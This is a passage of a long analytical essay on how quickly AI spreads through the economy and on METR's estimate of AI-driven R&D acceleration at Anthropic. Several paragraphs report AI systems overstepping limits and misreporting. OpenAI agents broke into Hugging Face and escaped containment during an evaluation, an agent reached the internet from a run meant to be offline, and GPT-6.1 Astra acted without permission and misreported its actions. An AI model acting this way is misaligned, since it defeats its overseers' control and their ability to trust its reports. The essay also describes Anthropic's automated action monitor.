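Anthropic's spending has grown even faster. Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reports from the company's stock-market filing that its own use of Claude, valued at list prices, first exceeded its monthly staff costs, excluding shares, in April 2026. That value grew more than 250-fold between January and September, doubling about every month. List prices include a profit margin, so the real cost was probably lower.

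The supply of chips may limit copying before money does. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* predicts a shortage soon, especially for agents that must keep a lot of text in memory. It also predicts that prices for the best models will rise while ordinary users move to smaller ones, so running copies of a new AGI would require chips that paying customers of older models also need.

### Anthropic's 30,000 agents

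In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. Soni reports this figure in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, citing *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published that September.

This counts agents that were actually working, so it avoids guessing how FLOP or tokens convert into people. But it covers only one platform in one company and none of the copies that serve Anthropic's customers, so it does not show how many agents Anthropic could run. The 30,000 agents are also not equivalent to 30,000 researchers, because many may be working on small parts of the same job or waiting for an experiment to finish. Even so, 30,000 is about three times the combined staff of the leading AI laboratories, which Epoch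 AI had put at about 10,000 a year earlier.

### Copies that pool what they learn

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, sees another advantage in identical copies, which is that they can pool what they learn. After he left Google in 2023, he compared them to 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them learns it.

Developers already use copies of a model to share learning during training. They give identical copies different text, and each copy calculates how its parameters should change to reduce its errors. The computers average these changes and apply the result to every copy, so each one benefits from text that only the others have processed. This works because a given parameter plays the same role in every copy. No two people have brains with the same connections, so nobody could pass on a skill by listing the strengths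 of their synapses, even if they could measure them.

People have to use language, which is much slower. Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated in 2019 that speech carries about 39 bits of information a second across a wide range of languages. At that speed, someone would need about 13,000 years to recite the parameters of the trillion-parameter model. A listener who wanted to learn one new fact wouldn't need most of those bits, so the gap in useful knowledge is smaller, but it is still very large for skills that are hard to put into words.

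After release, the copies no longer pool their lessons in this way. A lesson one copy learns from a customer reaches the others only when the developer trains a new version on records of the work, which takes weeks or months. Some customers will refuse to let a developer use their records. Copies can share written notes much sooner, but they are then using language, as people do.

Adding more copies also brings diminishing returns. Averaging the results of 100 copies reduces random error by a factor of ten, but another tenfold reduction takes 10,000 copies in total. If a million copies run into the same software bug, the group learns no more than it would from one copy. Pooling what the copies learn is most valuable when they do different work, as they might if they were spread across the economy. Epoch AI was describing this situation when it suggested that millions of digital workers could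 accumulate knowledge much faster than people.

### Harari on predators that rose too fast

A large workforce that appears suddenly could be a problem for everyone who has to adjust to it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari describes a biological precedent in *Sapiens* (2014). He argues that lions and sharks took millions of years to become top predators, so other species had time to evolve defences. As lions became deadlier, for example, gazelles became faster. But humans rose from the middle of the food chain so quickly that ecosystems could not adjust.

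We can test this by looking at what happened to large animals when people reached new continents. If Harari is right, the losses should be smallest in Africa, where other species evolved alongside humans, and greatest where people arrived suddenly with modern weapons and skills. In 2004, Anthony Barnosky and colleagues compiled the losses by genus (a group of closely related species) for mammals that weighed more than about 44 kilograms.

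| Continent | Genera lost in roughly the last 50,000 years | First humans |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 18% | Evolved there |
| Eurasia | 36% | Earlier human species, nearly 2 million years ago |
| North America | 72% | *Homo sapiens*, at least 15,000 years ago |
| South America | 83% | *Homo sapiens*, at least 14,000 years ago |
| Australia | 88% | *Homo sapiens*, roughly 50,000 to 65,000 years ago |

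The order fits Harari's claim very well. But Africa's losses might instead be low because its most vulnerable species had already died out. In that case, the surviving animals had always been hard to wipe out, rather than having adapted to humans. This resembles the selection effects that Shulman and Bostrom worried about, since a visitor to the Serengeti sees only the species that survived.

Researchers disagree about whether early humans caused those older African losses. In 2020, Søren Faurby and colleagues found that large carnivores in East Africa declined as the brains of human ancestors grew. Tyler Faith and colleagues argued in 2018 that the largest plant-eaters began to decline about 4.6 million years ago, long before any good evidence of hunting, and they blamed the spread of grassland.

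### The dispute over climate

Climate is the main rival explanation for the extinctions outside Africa. Many American extinctions happened between about 13,000 and 11,000 years ago, when the last ice age was ending and temperatures changed abruptly. Mathew Stewart and colleagues reported in 2021 that the numbers of large animals in North America followed changes in temperature rather than human population size. In Australia, the remains of many species are so poorly dated that the species may have disappeared before people arrived.

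But the same groups of animals had lived through earlier swings between ice ages and warm periods without losses on this scale. Climate also doesn't easily explain the extinctions on islands. Ground sloths survived in the Caribbean for thousands of years after they vanished from the American mainland, and disappeared at around the time people settled the islands. New Zealand's nine species of moa, large flightless birds, all died out within about 150 years of people arriving in about 1300, without any great change in the climate. In 2014, Christopher Sandom and colleagues compared extinctions around the world and found that the history of human settlement predicted them much better than climate did.

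Barnosky and colleagues concluded that human activity and climate change together explained the timing of the extinctions in the northern continents. This seems the most reasonable reading of the mainland evidence, though the loss of the moa shows that people could cause extinctions on their own.

Even if humans caused most of the extinctions, the animals may have adjusted their behaviour and still died out, because large mammals breed slowly. If a population of a million can grow by 3% a year but hunters kill 5%, it shrinks by about 2% a year and is gone in about 700 years, even if every animal is terrified of people. In 2001, John Alroy simulated this kind of gradual overhunting in North America. With slow human population growth and hunters who took whatever they met, the simulation correctly predicted whether 32 of 41 species survived or went extinct.

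Evolution could have done little in those 700 years, which are only 28 generations for an elephant-sized animal with 25 years between generations. By the formula for the spread of a gene, a new variant with a 1% advantage would need about 2,900 generations to spread through a population of a million. Even a variant with a 50% advantage would need nearly 60, though the formula is only rough for such strong selection.

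Animals can adapt much faster if a useful variant is already common or if they can learn. During Mozambique's civil war, from 1977 to 1992, poachers killed more than 90% of the elephants in Gorongosa National Park. They had no reason to shoot females born without tusks, and the tuskless share of females rose from about 18% to about 50%. Joel Berger and colleagues studied moose that had lived without wolves for generations. After wolves returned, mothers that had lost calves to them became wary of wolf calls within a single generation. Harari's contrast between slow evolution and fast humans leaves out these kinds of adaptation, though they were not enough to save the mammoth or the moa.

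### Where the analogy with institutions breaks

Governments and companies can prepare for millions of new AI workers, whereas mammoths could not know that hunters were coming until the hunters arrived. People have discussed AGI for decades, and they can measure how many chips exist and how fast that number is growing. They can also change their behaviour before anything goes wrong, while natural selection can only act after some animals have died.

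People decide how many copies of a model to run, whereas mammoths and elephants had no control over how many humans hunted them. Someone has to pay for the chips and electricity, firms can be slow to adopt the model, and developers or governments can deliberately pause.

But foresight helps only if people act on it as quickly as the situation changes. The value of Anthropic's internal use of Claude doubled about every month for eight months, so an organisation that reviewed its rules once a year could have found that almost everything it had to oversee was new. A limited supply of chips means that rate can't continue for long, but such fast growth might matter most in the first year after AGI. People who see the danger may also have no authority to act, and a company that refuses to run more copies may lose business to one that runs them.

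Institutions can adjust in a way no animal could, by putting copies of the AI to work on the problem. Anthropic already does this to some extent. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, an automated monitor checks every action by the agents on its internal platform before they carry it out, usually within seconds. In August, it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases go to a person. The automated checks can grow with the number of agents, but if there were a hundred times as many agents and the same share of cases went to people, people would have to judge 5,000 cases a week.

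## The case that AI spreads slowly through the economy

A developer can load a new model onto all its machines in a day, but its customers may need years to change how they work. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan, the critic of Moravec's paradox, and Sayash Kapoor expect the customers' slower adaptation to set the pace of change. They predict that AI will transform the economy about as much as electricity did, over decades. By "normal" they mean that AI will spread much as earlier technologies did, not that its effects will be small.

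The prediction that AI will spread slowly does not depend on AI progress slowing down. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) criticizes readers who became more sympathetic to its view because GPT-5 disappointed them, and says a sudden breakthrough should not count against the view either. The mathematical proofs of 2026 therefore don't refute the prediction. Evidence that AI is changing ordinary work much faster than past technologies did would seriously challenge it.

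### From a new method to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages that people often treat as one. The examples in the table come from Narayanan's World Bank presentation, also called *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Computing power and research ideas |
| Product development | An AI code editor | Reliability, safety testing, missing data |
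| Early adoption | Individuals creating simple apps with AI | Habits and the time it takes to learn |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Company structures, laws and social norms |

Even after a model can prepare a tax return correctly, somebody has to build a product that reads a client's records, and accountants have to learn when to trust it. Their firm may need to change its prices, its checks and the way it trains juniors, who used to learn by preparing simple returns. The tax authority may have to decide who pays for a mistake. A better model speeds up some of this, but it doesn't change the law on liability.

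### Electric motors and the forty-year delay

The 2025 essay's main precedent is the electrification of American factories. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, yet for nearly forty years electricity had little visible effect on productivity. The economic historian Paul David explained why in 1990. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them. Many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept everything else, which saved them very little.

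The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines in the order of the work. This required new buildings, which owners had to learn to run by experiment. Workers also had more autonomy in the new factories, so owners changed how they hired and trained people. By David's account, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and took about another twenty years to supply half.

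AI may not take as long to spread as electric motors did. Factory owners had to wait for power lines and replace machinery that still worked, while most offices already have the computers they need to use AI. Unlike a motor, a system that meets the definition of TED-AI could also do the work of the consultants and managers who redesign firms, and new companies could organise themselves around it from the start. Employees, regulators and owners would still have to accept the changes, so the delay would probably shrink rather than disappear.

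### Reasons for expecting decades

Some of the delay comes from the danger of mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier collected about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour or outcomes, such as whether someone will commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. A more complex system can fail in ways its developers do not notice. The hospital software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its accuracy in testing came partly from diagnoses doctors had already made.

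AI systems also gain real-world practice slowly. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar feedback loop, in which better cars collected better driving data, but the process took more than two decades because each version had to be safe enough for real roads.

Other knowledge stays inside the organisation that has it. Much of what a company's staff know is unwritten, and privacy rules or commercial secrecy may prevent an AI company from seeing the rest. Developers might therefore have to repeat the learning in each industry, and sometimes in each firm.

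AI also often speeds up a part of the work that was not the bottleneck. If lawyers on both sides of a dispute can produce documents faster, they may just produce more of them. Air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved can see the problems this causes.

These arguments are most convincing for medicine, driving and other work where an error can kill someone. They are less convincing for much office work, where a colleague can correct a bad spreadsheet before it does damage. The examples of failed or outdated software also predate today's agents, which can check their own work to some extent.

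### How the argument changed in 2026

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the field was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. They admitted only in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if such self-improvement happened.

By July 2026 the exception had become part of the main argument. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a conference of AI researchers that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for instance through recursive self-improvement. He said people should take that possibility seriously, but he still denied that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. He added that he had been advising lawyers and journalists on how to adapt, but software engineers and AI researchers had to adapt first.

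In Mounk's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan again expected the effects to take "decades, not months or years". But the new condition makes the theory harder to test, because the theory now fits both slow change and rapid change caused by AI improving itself. A fair test would be whether ordinary firms change rapidly without AI improving itself.

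### Users and revenue

People who think AI is spreading unusually fast often point to ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor call the usual comparisons with other services misleading, because Netflix charged a subscription, Spotify began by invitation only, and social networks are not much use until one's friends have joined. They also noted that ChatGPT apparently had only 200 million users a year later. But that slowdown did not last. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put weekly users at 800 million in October 2025, about a tenth of the world's population.

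Hours of use are more informative than the number of users, because someone who asks ChatGPT for one recipe a week counts as a weekly user. The 2025 essay cites a survey which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The corresponding gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made each assisted hour about 25% more productive. At that rate, people would have to use AI in 40% of all working hours to raise productivity by 10%.

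Narayanan and Kapoor also cite OpenAI's "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering. Nearly a year after OpenAI released the first of them, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose one on any given day. Most people had not changed their habits. OpenAI got around this by having GPT-5 choose between fast and slow answers automatically, and use of the thinking models then rose dramatically.

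Revenue is harder to dismiss, because customers have to pay. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, calls it his favourite benchmark. He reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026) that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first quarter, an annualised rate of 81-fold ($3^4=81$). Todd doubted that this could continue, because there was not enough computing power to serve so many customers.

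Revenue doesn't measure how much customers gain from AI, and a few enthusiastic firms can account for much of it. Still, a few more years of such growth would settle much of the argument. Starting from a round figure of $100 billion a year, revenue that grew eightfold annually would reach $51 trillion after three years, more than 40% of current world output. At the 2024 growth rate, it would reach $3.3 trillion. Unless growth slows soon, AI will transform the economy long before Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

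### Adoption and output in firms

Surveys of firms show much slower change. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey, the share of businesses that said they had recently used AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) and *AI and Employment* (Alex Tabarrok, 2026).

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, like the one for a useful gene. The odds of adoption, $p/(1-p)$, then grow by a constant factor each year:

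$$\frac{0.22/0.78}{0.18/0.82}\approx1.28\text{ in eight months, or about }1.46\text{ a year}$$

On this curve, half of American firms would be using AI by late 2029, and 90% by about 2035. Rounding in the two survey figures could move the first date by about a year and the second by about three. The Census measure counts all firms equally, whatever their size and however much they use AI, so the curve describes first use. A firm that uses AI to write an occasional email counts the same as one that has rebuilt its business around it. If reorganisation takes longer, as it did with electric motors, the later stages could easily last into the 2040s.

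Larger companies are further ahead. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on their earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%. That figure doesn't measure the size of the effect, so it would not change if a firm's gain grew from 1% of earnings to 10%. Companies also tend to pay for new technology before they benefit from it. The normal-technology view predicts a flat year like this, but such a year could also come just before a rapid rise.

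Software is one of the best places to look for an early effect of AI, because programmers adopted it sooner than most people. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). Some of the extra code may have had little value, and a release can also contain more than it used to.

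A simple calculation shows how the rest of the work could hold back releases. Suppose AI made coding 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changed. If coding takes up a fraction $f$ of the work behind a release, then

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/2.8}=1.3\quad\Rightarrow\quad f\approx0.36$$

The results would make sense if coding were about 36% of the job and the rest were deciding what to build, testing it and getting it approved. Even infinitely fast coding would then raise releases by only about 56%. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the remaining tasks determine the pace. The results are weaker evidence about AGI, because an AGI could by definition do most of those tasks too.

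Anecdotes from late 2026 suggest both slow and fast adoption. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #193*, quotes a logistics executive who heard from a large European company that it couldn't use AI because of German works councils, the bodies that represent employees. Dean Ball of OpenAI says he still meets companies among America's hundred largest that have no coding agents. But Cisco plans to have two people rewrite 98% of its old code within two years.

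The fast and slow figures conflict less than they seem to. User numbers and revenue mostly reflect people and firms starting to use AI products, while earnings and software releases depend more on what organisations do with them. User numbers and revenue could well rise steeply for several years before earnings and software releases change much.

### Systems that do not wait for ordinary firms

An AI laboratory can go through all four stages without any outside customers. Its staff know the tools, most of their work is already on a computer, and they can change their routines without a regulator's approval. Anthropic's agents already do much of the company's engineering. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects automated research to produce systems at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. This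 would not require banks or hospitals to adopt AI first. Narayanan could accept Patel's date for the invention and still expect banks and hospitals to take decades to go through the remaining stages.

Criminals and hostile states do not have to wait for organisations to slowly adopt AI either. Kapoor and Narayanan agree in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), so they make a separate argument about misuse. It depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders and on how well society prepares. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of jobs but thinks AI could quickly become dangerous in many fields.

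AI can cause harm on computer networks even before anyone tries to use it there. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during an internal evaluation. According to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* (2026), two models had escaped containment and reached the open internet. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 guide places AI's risks in deployment rather than development. The break-in is hard to reconcile with that view unless "deployment" includes a developer's own tests.

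### OpenAI's pauses and the model it withheld

Developers can also deliberately slow the spread of AI, as OpenAI did several times in 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused for two weeks the part of its training that prepares new models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026). It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after that hold ended.

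On 20 September, an agent in a training run that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to reach a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

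A few days later OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In tests, the model sometimes carried on without the user's permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Part of the problem was that training a model not to give up on difficult tasks can also make it more likely to exceed its instructions.

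OpenAI did not discard the work. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026) reported that the training pause did not cover GPT-6.1 Astra, and that OpenAI planned to build more GPT-6 models on the same base. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which may have come from that plan. OpenAI claims in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new model scores 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI also cut the price per token by 20%.

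By OpenAI's own ratings, the new model is also more dangerous in one respect. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that it is the company's first public model rated "high" for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI development. Like GPT-6 Astra, it has the top rating, "critical", for cybersecurity. OpenAI responded with more monitoring and stricter filters. The company had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it overstepped its instructions and misreported its actions, not because it was too capable, so a more capable model that behaved better could still go on sale.

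OpenAI gave up a planned launch, just before its annual developer conference, because of its own test results. But customers waited only a few weeks longer than planned for a stronger model, and OpenAI kept selling its other models in the meantime. A pause by one company also has little effect on when customers can buy a given level of ability, because three companies are so close. In November, Mowshowitz reported that Google's Gemini 4 Neon was one point behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a widely used index of model quality, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was three points ahead of it. Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) mentions that Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had both called for slower development that September. Both companies released new flagship models within about two months.

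A longer pause would probably need an agreement between the leading developers or a law that bound them all. Neither exists yet, and forecasts like that of Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

### Which definitions of AGI slow diffusion would delay

Most definitions of AGI describe what a system can do, so a developer could meet them while nearly every firm carried on as before.

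| Definition | Would slow diffusion delay it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus' two AGI questions | No | A developer only has to pass the tests and announce it |
| SAR | No | One company can meet it with its own computers |
| TED-AI | Probably not by much | The system must be able to do the jobs, but nobody has to give it them |
| LEAP's AGI | Only if it keeps the system off the market | The system must be on sale at a tolerable price, but nobody has to buy it |
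| Transformative AI | Yes | It requires an impact as large as the Industrial Revolution's |

TED-AI is a less certain case because the test gives the system three months to prepare. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about unwritten knowledge, a system might need longer than that to learn how particular companies work, and it could learn only if those companies gave it access. Whether LEAP's definition is met depends more on decisions like the one OpenAI made about GPT-6.1 Astra, because a withheld system doesn't count.

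Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a broader definition of AGI as a system that can perform every economically valuable task. This definition might never be met because, as they point out, a task loses much of its value once machines do it cheaply. People then move to other work, including jobs that don't exist yet, so the list of tasks AGI must perform keeps changing.

Slow diffusion could still delay all of these milestones by reducing the money available for chips. Developers pay for chips with revenue from customers and funding from investors who expect that revenue to grow. If firms stopped increasing their spending on AI because it wasn't affecting their earnings, developers would have to train smaller models than planned, and even a SAR inside a single company would probably arrive later. Revenue growth in early 2026 showed no sign of such a slowdown in spending.

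## METR's measurement of the pace of AI progress inside Anthropic

In 2020, Cotra used comparisons with brains, genomes and worms to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. She now works at METR, and she and other forecasters have moved away from biology. They now mostly measure recent progress and extend the trend, rather than estimating how much computing a mind might need.

Extending a trend gives the wrong date if the pace changes, and recursive self-improvement would change it. In November 2026, METR and OpenAI each published evidence on whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

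### How METR builds a time horizon

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of tasks a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The model itself may take more or less time.

1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, that take people anything from a few seconds to many hours.
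2. Skilled people do the tasks, and METR records how long they take. For some tasks it has to estimate the time.
3. The model attempts each task several times.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

One way to write the curve is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{k}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $k$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If $k$ is 1 and the horizon is an hour, the model succeeds on a third of two-hour tasks and 80% of fifteen-minute tasks. Real curves can be flatter. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes, so an employer who needs reliable work should expect much less than the headline figure suggests.

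| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (when METR tested it) | At least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). METR corrected its method two months later, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

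The horizon's measured growth rate depends on the starting year. In METR's January 2026 data, the horizon doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. The first rate multiplies it by 3.6 each year, and the second by 17. Later estimates of the doubling time from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute are about four months, which means eightfold growth each year. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, the horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours in January 2027 at the 89-day rate, in spring 2027 at the four-month rate, and in January 2028 at the 196-day rate.

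METR calls any value above 16 hours unreliable because it has few tasks that long. If it had ten eight-hour tasks and $k$ were 0.6, close to the value for Claude Opus 4.6, a model that completed six would have a horizon of about 16 hours. A model that completed seven would have a horizon of 33 hours. One lucky attempt or one faulty marking program could therefore double the result.

Another common complaint is that performance on software tasks is weak evidence about performance on other work. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* argues that software tasks might be the most important ones. That is reasonable if the question is whether AI can speed up AI research, which is largely programming, but less convincing for LEAP's AGI, which has to outperform professionals in every office occupation.

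### Capability indices

A capabilities index avoids relying on one set of tasks. Epoch AI's version, the ECI, combines many benchmarks by giving each model $m$ an ability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$. The expected score is then

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

where $a_b$ is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores. This makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests together.

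On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and an $a_b$ of 0.1, a model with an ability of 140 would score 50%, and models at 150, 160 and 170 would score 73%, 88% and 95%. The last ten points of ability add only seven percentage points to the score. Once models score close to 100%, a small error in the score causes a large error in the index, so developers need a steady supply of harder tests.

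GPT-4 scored about 126 on the ECI, GPT-5 scored 150, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI puts the recent trend at about 14 points a year. If time horizons double every four months, each doubling corresponds to roughly five points. Steady progress on the index and exponential progress in time horizons therefore describe the same trend, and neither shows that AI is speeding up.

Separate evidence suggests that AI progress did speed up around 2024. Epoch AI tested four measures of progress since 2023, and three of them, including the ECI and METR's time horizon, clearly rose faster than a single straight trend would predict. The best fit used two trends, with models that reason before answering improving two to three times as fast as those that don't. But several other curves fitted each measure about as well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise rate.

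### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Outsiders can apply these measures only to models that companies have released. METR avoided this limit in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and records of AI use.

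METR did not try the unreleased models itself, but it saw their scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. METR dated unreleased models by when most Anthropic employees got access to them.

Using the AECI, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, METR found that scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had therefore made about two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year.

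The later unreleased models make a lasting change of pace more likely. From the public models alone, one could reasonably conclude that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-off jump, because Anthropic calculated that it was nearly six points above the earlier trend, while Claude Opus 4.7, which came out after it, was only about one point above. Anthropic had reported 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) attributes the difference from METR's 1.9 to the additional models.

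### How firm the figure of 1.9 is

The confidence interval makes the estimate look more certain than it is. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not METR's choice of models or its assumptions about task difficulty. When METR changed the analysis, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most alternatives that assumed a different spread of task difficulty fitted the data about equally well, so the data do not give a strong reason to prefer 1.9.

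The estimated acceleration also depends on how fast progress was in the earlier period. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the index now rises by 23 points a year. If it used to rise by 12, progress is now 1.9 times as fast. But if some early models were better than their scores showed and the true earlier rate was 15, progress is only 1.5 times as fast. METR lists an unusually slow start at Anthropic as one reason it might be overestimating the acceleration.

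The estimate falls to 1.4 with models from all developers included. METR gives two possible explanations and does not choose between them. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case its own series may be the better guide to real ability.

METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times that rate. Most, but not all, of the team agreed, and the judgement rests partly on evidence that Anthropic would not let METR publish. An AI can get much better at tasks a computer can mark without improving as much at messier work, such as choosing which experiment to run next.

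METR also admits that the estimate could be too low. Some growth rates had risen further just before the assessment ended, and the AECI has sometimes understated how much more useful a new model was.

### AI's share of the speed-up

Progress can accelerate because a company spends more on chips or hires more people. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. It thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

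The simplest reading of the 80% figure is that AI accounts for 80% of the increase in pace. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be improving at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI. But METR calls the 80% a guess, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

AI mostly helps Anthropic's researchers and does not yet replace them. METR found that AI could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although staff described "signs of life". This is recursive self-improvement only in the loose sense that AI speeds up the development of better AI, not yet in the stronger sense that an AI designs and trains its successor without help.

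### Why claims of twelvefold productivity count for little

Anthropic's employees gave a far higher figure. They used emoji reactions to answer informal Slack polls about how much AI helped them. In October, those using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months before.

METR treats these polls as very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and a faster employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. If AI made 55% of the work behind a new model 12 times as fast and did not speed up the rest, the whole job would be only about twice as fast. Someone who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait for chips to run it.

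AI also changes which work people do. One researcher said that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now try many more ideas. Running 12 times as many experiments produces much less than 12 times the value if the extra ones are those people previously thought weren't worth the setup time.

People are also bad at judging their own speed. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced programmers did some tasks with AI and some without. Afterwards they believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI. In an update, METR (2026) judged that programmers had probably become faster with AI, but its new data were too weak to show by how much. Some people now run several agents at once, which makes it hard to record how long any one task takes.

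METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's surveys in its review of the company's February 2026 risk report, objecting to the small sample, the wording and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

The amount of code is easier to measure, but it has similar problems. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) used standard economic models to estimate the possible effect on researchers. He calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. Even if he is right, more than doubling individual researchers' output would not necessarily make Anthropic's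 models improve twice as fast.

### The redacted evidence

Nobody outside METR and Anthropic can fully check the assessment. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. It also says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have settled the argument.

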